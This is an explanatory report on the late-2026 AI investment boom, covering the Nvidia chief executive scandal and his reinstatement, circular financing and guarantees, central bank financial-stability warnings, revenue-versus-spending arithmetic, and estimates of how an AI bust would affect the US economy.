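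Since the election, the winners have sounded more moderate than they did during the campaign. Hinojosa told CNN that she didn't hate data centres, only the way they had taken advantage of Texas, and that the state could work well with Elon Musk's companies on its own terms. Crowley had backed a moratorium as a candidate. Two days after the vote, he was discussing disclosure of water and energy use, a requirement for community support, and protection for people who pay electricity bills, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

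The industry has made concessions too. The day after the election, a trade group whose members include the data centre companies Digital Realty and Vantage pledged to be open about their plans and not to drain local power and water. OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

Hinojosa still intends to impose a new pause, according to Rystad Energy. Because Abbott lifted his on 17 November, developers have about two months to get projects approved before she can impose hers, and each permit they obtain in that time reduces the number of projects she can stop.

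## How did a scandal at Nvidia come to threaten other AI companies?

*The Economist*'s other reason for expecting a crash was the scandal at Nvidia. Most AI companies depend on Nvidia's chips, and some also depend on its money, because Nvidia owns stakes in customers and guarantees some of their debts. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports linking him to a suspected Chinese spy, investors feared that this financial support would shrink. By 23 November, Huang had returned to his job, and Nvidia was not publicly known to have broken a commitment to any customer.

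### From the first report to the resignation

The New York Times published the first report on 29 October, as Tangermann (2026) noted in *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*. The newspaper reported that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Beijing denies that she was a spy. The story mattered to Nvidia because she had been an executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that buys Nvidia's chips.

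The US government had known for about a year. Officials first briefed President Trump in late 2025 and he chose to take no action, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Barber (2026) in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings*. Trump later took Huang with him on a trip to Beijing. He had received more intelligence in May, before the trip, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump knew about China spying on Nvidia before Beijing trip*.

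On Sunday 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. The directors said they had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. In an email to staff the same day, published as *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologised for his personal conduct and promised to cooperate, but didn't confirm the relationship the newspaper had described. On 10 November the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to investigate. According to Barber's summary, Trump called Huang that day and urged him to fight for his job.

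Huang resigned a day later. Accounts disagree about the date, and Roberts (2026), in *A week is a long time in …stock markets*, puts the resignation after Nvidia's quarterly results of 17 November. But Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice a listed company must file with the US regulator after a major event, shows that the board accepted the resignation on 11 November, effective immediately, and that Nvidia announced it before the market opened on the 12th. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

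Nvidia gave no reason for changing its mind, but the news had got worse since the board declared its confidence. The New York Times had reported a second relationship, with a senior Nvidia executive. It had also reported that a government investigation of Megaspeed stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Nvidia's chief lawyer asked the investigators about it.

At first the scandal seems to have done little to Nvidia's share price. Nvidia lost 8.8% in election week, when the first report was already public, but the chip index fell further, so investors still thought Nvidia safer than its rivals. The resignation was a bigger shock, and Nvidia's shares were down more than 11% before the market opened on 12 November, according to Tangermann. When the cover appeared they were 29% below their level in early September, but some of that fall came before anyone had reported on Huang's private life.

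### The reinstatement

On 17 November Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, told analysts that it did not intend to bring Huang back. Elon Musk and many other technology founders lobbied for his return (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next morning.

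Nvidia said its directors were now satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead, and were confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk. That input is less reassuring because President Trump had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before. Nvidia had also pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom, according to Barber.

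The board's investigation has continued since Huang's reinstatement, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang but wanted Nvidia to keep examining its own compliance with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Nolan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. By 25 November the directors were also under scrutiny, according to the headline of Oneindia's *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO* (2026).

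### Dependence on one executive

Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years. The board had never had a chair until he left, and it had no permanent successor ready. Cloud companies plan data centres around chips that Nvidia hasn't released yet, so if a new chief executive delayed or redesigned those chips, the cloud companies' plans would slip too.

There is no evidence that this happened. Kress had been chief financial officer since 2013, the rest of the management stayed, and Nvidia forecast higher sales for the next quarter five days after announcing the resignation. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, judged that the company was working normally. But Huang was away for only 12 days, and a chip takes years to design, so nobody could have seen the damage from a longer absence.

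Investors clearly thought he mattered. According to Nolan, Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on the day he returned. Some of that rise probably reflected his standing with the president rather than his skill as a manager. The president praised him that day and said his return posed no risk to national security. Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its best products, so it benefits from having a chief executive the president likes.

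### Chip sales to China

American politicians were arguing about Nvidia's sales to China well before the scandal, as PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026) points out. The scandal gave those who wanted tighter controls a new argument and a specific case to cite.

Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of chips from Nvidia over two years, and officials suspect that some of them ended up in China, according to reports by the BBC and others collected by Torres (2026) in *The Jensen Huang Debacle and the AI Bubble*. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had already looked into the allegations and found no evidence of wrongdoing. In its account of the halted government investigation, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department after an email from Nvidia's lawyer. The timing suggests that the email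 led to the handover but does not prove it.

A ban on direct sales to China would barely change Nvidia's forecasts. In August, two months before the first report, Nvidia already assumed it would sell no data centre computing chips there. It made the same assumption on 17 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's results. Losing Megaspeed wouldn't hurt much either, because its two years of purchases come to about 4% of Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter alone.

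Tighter rules on the many other buyers in South-East Asia would be more serious and would affect companies besides Nvidia. US export controls generally apply to chips above a certain performance, whoever makes them, so AMD would face the same limits. Data centre companies in Singapore or Malaysia could be unable to get chips for buildings they had already borrowed to build. American cloud companies might benefit, since demand for chips still exceeded supply in October and Nvidia could sell them the chips it could no longer export.

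The government's position was unclear. On 11 November Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had stalled the curbs. Barber writes that Trump had backed wider sales. Both accounts could be true if they concern different chips or months.

The scrutiny was real, and on 17 November Nvidia set up a board committee, advised by outside experts, to oversee national security and export controls. But nothing suggests that new restrictions had reduced sales at Nvidia or its rivals by the time Huang returned.

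### Nvidia's money

Investors worried most about Nvidia's financial ties to other AI companies. According to Nolan, some feared that without Huang, Nvidia's investments in these companies and its support for them could weaken or collapse. Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital had given a similar warning on 13 November.

Nvidia has made large promises to both its suppliers and its customers. The amounts below come from secwatch.observer and GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, which describes Nvidia's position in August.

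| What Nvidia has promised | Amount | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| To buy supplies and manufacturing capacity | $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier | chip manufacturers and memory makers |
| To pay for cloud services | $29 billion | cloud companies, which also buy Nvidia's chips |
| Credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio | up to $105 billion | OpenAI and those financing the campus |

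Nvidia also owns shares in some customers and has signed long leases on data centres.

The first row is the largest, at $390 billion. The goods Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost it roughly $29 billion, about a quarter of its sales. At that rate $390 billion would cover more than three years of supplies, so Nvidia is counting on sales to keep growing fast. If they don't, it will have to pay for parts it can't use or persuade its suppliers to accept less, and the suppliers may have built factories to fill those orders.

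The credit support is circular financing in the form of a guarantee. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a data centre that an AI lab will rent. With Nvidia's promise to pay if the lab can't, a lender might charge 6% a year, or $600 million. Without it, the developer might pay the 15% that some neoclouds already pay, or $1.5 billion. The extra $900 million a year could stop the project, and Nvidia would lose the chip sale.

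The danger was to the next round of projects, whose owners were hoping for Nvidia's help, because the chief executive's resignation didn't cancel guarantees the company had already signed. By 23 November Nvidia was promising to be "disciplined and selective" about such support, as Croucher (2026) reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. That is the best evidence that Nvidia's help for its customers might shrink, but it shows only a change in tone. Nvidia may also have been responding to its falling share price, or to doubts about AI spending that had troubled investors since October.

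Neoclouds would suffer first if Nvidia became less generous, but it is unclear whether the scandal caused their shares to fall. CoreWeave's shares were already falling in mid-October, two weeks before the first report, and fell again in election week, when investors were also worried about the Democrats' victory.

### Nvidia's weight in share indexes

Because Nvidia was so large, its troubles also affected people who had never chosen to buy its shares. In an index such as the S&P 500, larger companies have more weight. A company's effect on the index is its weight multiplied by the percentage change in its share price. If a company with an 8% weight falls 20% and every other share price stays the same, the index falls 1.6%.

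Nvidia made up an estimated 8.5% of the S&P 500 on 6 October, when it was worth a little under $6 trillion and all the companies in the index together were worth roughly $66 trillion. The estimate allows for shares held by insiders, which the index leaves out. At that weight, a 20% fall in Nvidia's shares would have lowered the index by about 1.7%. Nvidia's weight shrank as its shares fell faster than the rest of the market. At a weight of 7%, the same fall would lower the index by 1.4%.

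When AI companies' share prices fall, many people's savings lose value. In *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* (National Memo, 2026), Dean Baker expects heavy losses for people whose retirement money is in index funds and for pension funds that invested in AI companies.

A fall in Nvidia's share price can hurt other companies if frightened savers withdraw their money from index funds. If they take $10 billion out of S&P 500 funds when Nvidia's weight is 8%, the funds sell $800 million of Nvidia's shares and $9.2 billion of everyone else's, including companies that have nothing to do with AI. If savers don't withdraw money, the funds don't have to sell anything, because Nvidia's share of each fund shrinks automatically as its price falls.

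The arithmetic is certain, but there was little sign of savers rushing out of index funds before the cover appeared. On 13 November, the day after Nvidia announced the resignation, chip shares fell further while the US market as a whole closed mixed. Large withdrawals from index funds would probably have pushed down shares outside the chip industry as well.

### One man's conduct or a fragile structure?

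Huang's private life has no effect on how many people use AI or how much computing they need. On this view, his resignation was no threat to other AI companies, and investors who sold those companies' shares because of it made a mistake. Croucher argued that the crisis at Nvidia could not explain a fall across the whole market. He thought high interest rates mattered more, as did the sale of Anthropic's shares, which tested how much investors would pay for an AI company.

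Roberts, a Marxist economist who expects the boom to end badly, also thought that the saga had changed little or nothing. He said that CoreWeave was already 70% below its highest price of the past year before the saga began, Oracle 56% and Micron 50%. He gets the date of the resignation wrong, so some of those losses may have come after it. But the chip index had lost more than a fifth of its value by 2 November, when only one report about Huang had appeared, four days earlier, so he is right that the decline began before the saga.

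Torres took the opposite view two days before Nvidia announced the resignation. Torres wrote that Nvidia was at the centre of a tangle of circular financing and that its fall would be immensely bad for the AI industry, but that some of the warnings were exaggerated.

Share prices alone don't show which view is right. According to Croucher, the Nasdaq fell 10% and Nvidia 23% in the week after the cover. Nvidia's fall could account for the whole drop only if the company made up more than two-fifths of the index, and its share was far smaller. Other companies' shares must have fallen too, either because something else was driving the market down, as Croucher thinks, or because Nvidia's troubles were hurting them, as Torres feared.

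Nvidia's sales by customer type show how much of the demand for chips could depend on Nvidia's own support. Hyperscalers, which can draw on older businesses, bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The other $47.5 billion came from a mixed group of neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to that group had almost tripled in a year, accounting for more than half of the growth in data centre revenue.

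Only some companies in the mixed group rely on Nvidia's money, so well under half of Nvidia's data centre sales are directly at risk if it stops helping customers. The indirect risk is harder to measure, because hyperscalers also buy chips to rent to labs such as OpenAI. Most buyers would keep ordering chips if Nvidia helped customers less, but its sales would grow more slowly, and it has promised its suppliers $390 billion on the assumption that growth won't slow.

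The scandal therefore had little effect on existing chip orders, as some people had predicted, but it could affect future orders more than they expected. Some of those orders depend on buyers being able to borrow, and lenders are willing partly because of Nvidia's guarantees. The affair made investors look more closely at this arrangement. Huang's return calmed them, but Nvidia could still owe up to $105 billion, nearly as much as it sells in a quarter, if OpenAI can't pay for its campus in Ohio.

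## Can AI earn enough to repay what is being spent on it?

Nvidia will have to honour its guarantees only if its customers earn too little to pay their bills. AI companies now earn far less than the spending requires. AI revenue would have to reach roughly ten times its current level by 2030 to repay what the largest technology companies plan to invest. Revenue has been growing fast enough to make that possible, but lenders now cover much of the gap, and they could stop lending before the revenue arrives.

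### What the central banks found

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its twice-yearly review of financial risks on 18 November, a few days after the cover. The ECB cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could together invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030, as Croucher reported. It also found that free cash flow had turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers, despite the income from their older businesses.

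Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". He added that circular financing made it hard to tell how much demand was genuine.

Hyperscalers have sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market this year, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026). Investors have begun to charge them higher interest than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term loans. The ECB thinks this may mean that investors find the ratings too generous.

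Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. A hyperscaler often agrees to rent a data centre that another company will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a debt until it starts using the building. In mid-2026 the ECB put such unrecorded commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method.

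On 26 November, the Bank of England forecast that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others.

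The Bank's own estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion is a different measure, which adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It covers only six companies, including SpaceX. Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the figure is not a loss. A 15-year lease, for example, does no harm to a company that fills the building with paying customers.

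Neither central bank predicted a crash. The ECB did not go as far as calling AI a bubble, and it accepted that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. The Bank of England found that trouble had so far spread little between markets.

The hyperscalers can also easily afford the interest on their debts. The five largest American builders of AI data centres paid a combined $10 billion last year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn*. Google's cash flow alone was about $64 billion in a single quarter. Oracle is the weakest of the five, with debts of about 2.5 times its sales.

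Most hyperscalers could restore their free cash flow by building less. For example, if a company earns 100 and cuts its spending from 130 to 80, its free cash flow rises from minus 30 to plus 20. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, argued that such a slowdown would make the boom last longer. But the company's suppliers would lose 50 in sales, which could ruin them.

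### How much revenue would be enough?

A rough formula gives the revenue that new equipment has to bring in during its first year:

revenue needed ≈ spending × (1 ÷ useful life + cost of capital) ÷ gross margin

Suppose companies spend $740 billion in a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the United States now spends somewhat more, $840 billion a year, on data centres and their equipment. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years, that lenders and shareholders want a return of 8% a year, and that companies keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying running costs such as electricity.

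Each year the equipment loses a fifth of its value, or $148 billion. The 8% return comes to another $59 billion. Together these come to about $207 billion, and the owners must take in $345 billion to have that much left after running costs.

The revenue needed depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. If owners have to replace it after three years, it loses $247 billion of value a year, and that requirement rises by almost half.

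| Assumptions | Revenue needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 8% cost of capital, 60% margin | $345 billion |
| Three-year life | $510 billion |
| 15% cost of capital, as some neoclouds pay | $432 billion |
| 40% margin | $518 billion |

A chip can become unprofitable within five years even if it keeps working for longer. If a new chip does the same work with half the electricity, its owner can charge less, and the owner of the old chip has to match that price or leave it idle.

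The formula leaves out several things, some of which make the target too low and others too high.

- It treats everything as short-lived equipment. If 30% of the money went on buildings and power systems that last 20 years, the revenue needed would be about $290 billion.
- It leaves out taxes, the salaries of researchers and the cost of training new models. A lab has to pay for all of these before it makes a profit.
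- It assumes that the equipment starts earning at once, although a data centre without a grid connection earns nothing.
- It gives no credit for benefits that never appear as AI revenue. If AI helps Meta choose better advertisements, the extra income appears under advertising.

Companies often deduct the falling value of their equipment before they report a gross margin, so using such a margin in the formula counts that cost twice. Revenue is also easy to count twice. If a user pays a lab $10 and the lab passes $6 to a cloud company, the two companies report $16 in revenue between them, but only the user's $10 is available to cover their combined spending.

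The biggest omission is that companies invest every year. If they spread the ECB's $5.5 trillion evenly over 2026 to 2030, they will spend $1.1 trillion a year, and by 2030 they will own five years' worth of equipment of different ages. They would then need about $2.3 trillion of revenue a year under the original assumptions, or about $1.9 trillion if the buildings last longer. Both figures overstate the need because they treat all the spending as AI spending, when some of it is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

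These totals are a little below TS Lombard's estimate that AI revenue must reach $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030. From about $200 billion now, revenue would have to grow by roughly 75% to 85% a year for four years to reach $1.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion, and nearly double every year to reach TS Lombard's range. Over the past year it appears to have roughly quadrupled. Revenue could therefore still reach these totals if growth slowed considerably, but not if it slowed to the pace of an ordinary successful industry.

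### Anthropic's slowing growth

Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of how quickly that slowdown might come. The lab took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing of 2 November. Revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144% the quarter before.

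Some slowing in percentage growth is inevitable, because doubling sales is harder for a large company than a small one, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars. Those percentages imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly revenue rose by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and only about $5.4 billion in the third.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. It said the main cause was expensive short-term contracts for computing. The loss was about 3% of revenue, which is modest for a company growing so fast. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

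Anthropic's future spending commitments are more worrying. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

It can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing. At 47% growth a quarter, its annual revenue would reach $500 billion in a little over a year. At 15% that would take about three and a half years, and at 5% about ten. In the slowest case, it would have to pay for most of the computing long before the revenue arrived, unless its suppliers agreed to wait.

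Anthropic's results alone can't show whether the industry will earn enough to repay its spending. The company may have lost customers to rivals, or it may have been short of computing power to sell, which would fit its complaint about costly short-term contracts. More data centres would help it grow if it was short of computing power, but would make its position worse if customers have started to buy less.

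### Are cheap models good enough?

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, thinks AI labs will never earn enough, because most customers don't need their best products. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. He says their most advanced models are expensive and virtually nobody has any use for them. Chinese companies offer cheap models that can do nearly everything customers want. Many of these are open-weight models, which a business can download and run on its own computers without sending its data to another company.

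AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Baker asked Google's Gemini for current prices, and the answer was $10 to $40 per million tokens of output for the leading American models and 28 cents to $6 for the leading Chinese ones. A chatbot is a poor source for prices, but few people dispute that the gap is wide. A million tokens is enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each, which would cost 47 cents in total with one of the cheapest Chinese models, from Alibaba.

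The American labs also sell cheap models, at about 50 cents per million tokens, but Baker doubts that they can earn enough from them. To earn $500 billion a year at that price, a lab would have to sell a quintillion tokens, the equivalent of about 75 trillion papers. He can't see where so much demand would come from, and he expects prices to fall further.

His arithmetic is right, but 75 trillion papers is a misleading comparison, because software agents produce large amounts of text that nobody reads. An agent is a program that works through a long task by itself. It may write code, test it, find a mistake and start again hundreds of times before it hands over a short result. A quintillion tokens is about 125 million a year for every person on Earth. It would be absurd to expect people to read that much, but producing it is a very ambitious goal, not an absurd one, for machines that run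 day and night.

Baker also assumes that the labs will have to sell nearly everything at the lowest price. At $40 per million tokens instead of 50 cents, they could earn the same $500 billion by selling one-eightieth as many tokens. Anthropic's $17 billion in a single quarter strongly suggests that there is demand for its more expensive models, although some of that money presumably came from cheaper ones. A company that pays an engineer $100 an hour may gladly spend $40 to save her an afternoon, even if a 50-cent model would have done the job on the third attempt.

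His figure for the revenue the labs need is also questionable, because he gives no calculation for it. Split evenly, $1 trillion a year is $500 billion for each lab. If Anthropic had to pay all $895 billion of its commitments over five years, it would pay $179 billion a year. It has other costs and will probably sign more contracts, but these would have to add $321 billion a year to bring the total to $500 billion.

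Baker's stronger argument is about competition, and the ECB partly agrees with him. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB named cheaper AI models as one possible threat to investors' profit expectations. A lab can charge a high price only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives. If cheap models catch up within months, the lab has only those months to earn back what it spent developing each new model.

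Cheap models are less of a danger to the cloud companies. A business that replaces Claude with a Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and it may rent them from Amazon. The cloud companies lose only if customers need less computing overall. If new models need a tenth of the computing for each task and customers ask for 20 times as many tasks, they use twice as much computing as before. If they ask for only five times as many, they use half as much, and some data centres stand empty.

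So far, revenue has grown fast while prices have fallen, which suggests that lower prices have led customers to use much more AI. Nobody knows how long that will continue. Baker's strongest evidence is that revenue growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter while prices have kept falling.

Joseph Stiglitz, who won the Nobel prize in economics, also predicted that the AI investment bubble would break, at a conference in Delhi on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI bubble will break; India should be worried* (2026). His reputation gives the prediction some weight, but economists have been better at recognising bubbles than at predicting when they will end, which investors also need to know.

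### Does useful technology make money for its builders?

In *What the AI doomsters get wrong* (2026), the German economics commentator Wolfgang Münchau took the other side, calling the fall in election week a correction, not a crash. He had built a media app in one night by having ChatGPT write detailed instructions for Claude, and he thought software developers would have charged him a fortune for it. He argued that nobody can uninvent such a technology and that the United States can't abandon it while China is close behind.

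The article appeared on 9 November, before the market had a much worse week following the cover, but the fall in prices doesn't refute it. He argues that AI is too useful and too important to national security for the boom to end. Many people who have used the tools for serious work would agree with the first point.

But a product can be very useful to a customer without earning its supplier much. Say the app would have cost $50,000 to commission and Münchau paid $200 for his subscriptions. He is $49,800 better off, and the labs have $200 to put towards their data centres. They could charge him more if nobody else sold anything similar, but Münchau himself says that the top Chinese companies are not far behind, which is why Baker expects prices to stay low.

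Rivalry with China is a better reason to expect continued spending than to expect profits. Governments have often kept strategic industries alive without making their shareholders rich. An American government that feared losing to China might buy computing power or guarantee loans, and either would make a collapse in investment less likely. But it might equally let investors take their losses and let new owners run the data centres.

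The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended that way, as Croucher notes. Companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up, and the networks stayed in use, often under owners who had bought them cheaply. The ECB warns that AI could follow the same course, with too many data centres and heavy losses for lenders, even if the technology transforms the economy. Chips, unlike cables, will be obsolete by the time late demand arrives, so data-centre lenders have to be right about when demand will come as well as about the technology.

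Optimists can reply that high share prices make sense even if most AI companies fail. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how ECB economists set out this idea on the bank's blog in August. If a company has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 90% chance of being worth 50, a sensible investor might pay 145 for it, the probability-weighted average. If the good outcome doesn't happen, the price falls by about two-thirds, even though nobody has made a mistake. The economists' other explanation for high prices was that investors had become overconfident, in which case the fall could be faster and deeper. They expected a correction at some point under either explanation, so even if today's prices are reasonable, a crash is still possible.

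### How a shortfall could become a crash

Disappointing revenue needn't cause a crash. If companies had paid for everything with their own profits, weak revenue would mean lower returns for shareholders and slower building. Debt makes a sudden fall possible because borrowers have to make payments on fixed dates, even if revenue falls short.

Refinancing is the first danger. The ECB noted that many of the debts will outlast the useful life of the chips they pay for. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion, spend $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on a building, and repay $1 billion a year. After five years it would still owe $5 billion, and its chips would be obsolete. To keep earning, it would need to borrow another $6 billion for new ones, bringing its debt to $11 billion. Annual interest on that would be $660 million at 6%, or $1.1 billion at 10%. If lenders had lost confidence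 and refused, the company couldn't replace its chips and would have no way to repay the first loan.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, use the term "shadow borrowing" for the debts of companies set up to own data centres that hyperscalers rent. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, cost $27 billion and belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80%. Its debt doesn't appear in Meta's accounts. The BIS researchers say trouble at such companies could spread through refinancing, private lenders pulling back and creditors calling on guarantees. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the full debt behind the AI build-out will gradually move onto the technology companies' books, damaging their credit ratings just when they need to borrow.

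Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup in December 2007, when the bank took back $49 billion of assets that it had kept in separate vehicles. But Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans, which lenders could decline to renew within weeks. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB conference, argues that AI has safer backers, since pension funds and insurers have money to invest for decades and don't face sudden withdrawals. He thinks a data centre that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund with obligations due in 20 years. This argument is good for the building but weak for the chips inside, which will need replacing several times before the pension fund gets its money back.

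Collateral, the property a borrower pledges in case it can't repay, could turn a slow decline into a fast one. Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth $10 billion and has borrowed $8 billion against them, under a contract that limits the loan to 80% of their value. A better chip comes out, and the old ones are now worth $7 billion. The contract now allows a loan of only $5.6 billion, so the neocloud has to repay $2.4 billion immediately. If it sells chips to raise the money, it pushes down the price of used chips, and other neoclouds with similar loans then exceed their limits too.

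Investors who borrow to buy shares face the same problem, and it can hurt them quickly. In July the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed when its bets on AI with borrowed money went wrong, and its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion, according to Colliander. The market could absorb one such loss, since the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq set records less than three months later.

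Cancelled orders would hurt even companies that had borrowed nothing. A neocloud that couldn't refinance would stop buying chips, and a hyperscaler that saw rents falling would postpone its next data centre. Nvidia, which has promised its suppliers $390 billion, would lose sales and have less money to invest in customers or guarantee their loans, so some of those customers would cancel orders too. Each cancellation would make sense for the company making it, but together they would reduce the demand that other companies had planned for.

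Long contracts with labs protect a cloud company only while the labs can pay. If a lab can't, its contract is worth little just when the cloud company most needs the money.

Few signs of such a spiral had appeared by the time the central banks wrote. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, but that the effects on other companies had been small and temporary and the ECB saw no significant effect on governments. Euro-area banks had few bad loans and little direct exposure to AI. The ECB worried more about investment funds, which own many AI shares and have started to buy AI companies' bonds, and about the money that banks borrow from those funds.

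### What would a fall in AI investment do to the US economy?

Most published estimates suggest that in an AI bust the American economy would slow but keep growing. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying the economy would take "a painful hit", though economists were still debating its size. The estimates below range from a loss of a fraction of a percentage point of growth to a loss of about two points.

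| Who | What they assume | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | companies cut back AI investment, but demand for AI services holds up | growth about 0.3 points lower, no recession |
| Jason Furman | the data centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second, no recession |
| Bloomberg Economics | the S&P 500 falls 20%, construction stops, borrowing costs rise and uncertainty spreads | growth 1.5 points lower in 2027, with two quarters of contraction |
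| Dario Perkins, TS Lombard | the S&P 500 falls 30% and technology shares 40% | about 2 points off national income |

The lower estimates are so low because they account for imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to US investment and subtract $100 for the import, so American output doesn't change. If the company cancels the order, Taiwan loses the sale and American output still doesn't change. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, analysed the spending using the Federal Reserve staff's model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of national income, but about three-quarters of that went on imports. The build-out by itself had made the economy only about 0.3% larger.

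AI's share of total investment can therefore overstate how much the economy depends on AI. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) says that AI investment accounted for a substantial share of economic growth. That can be true before imports are subtracted even if the contribution is small afterwards. Lower spending alone is also hard to reconcile with Perkins's 2 points if most of the equipment comes from abroad. The figure is easier to explain if the fall in share prices causes much of the damage.

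Share prices matter because people spend more when they feel richer. In Furman's simulation, the rise in AI shares added as much to the economy as the data centres did, and together they had made it about 0.6% larger. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each additional dollar of shares they own. If they cut back at the same rate when prices fall, a loss of $3 trillion would reduce spending by $81 billion, or about 0.2% of national income. Chinn did not expect this to make the economy shrink, because consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year.

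The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $66 trillion in early October. If they lost 20%, the larger fall that Bloomberg Economics assumes, spending would drop by about $360 billion, or 1.1% of national income, at the same rate of 2.7 cents per dollar. The effect in the first year would be smaller, because foreigners own some of those shares and families take time to change their habits. Even so, the assumed fall in share prices could explain much of the gap between Bloomberg's estimate and the others.

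In Bloomberg's scenario, data centre construction stops. Capital Economics instead expects companies to finish what they have started, and forecasts slower growth in AI investment in 2027 and a fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The same loss of investment does less harm when spread over two years, because builders and electricians have time to find other work.

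Some of that work may come from industries that the boom has squeezed. Furman points out that the economy was already close to full employment, so the Federal Reserve raised interest rates partly to offset the extra demand from AI. Higher rates hurt housebuilding and other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of national income in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If AI spending dropped, rates could come down and some of this investment might return. In Bloomberg's model, the Fed cuts rates three or four times, 董 reports. It would have less room to cut if expensive oil kept inflation high.

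Cancelled orders could hurt other countries more. In Bloomberg's scenario, output falls by about 4% in Taiwan and more than 2% in South Korea, because their factories make the chips. The worldwide loss would be about $1.6 trillion in the first year.

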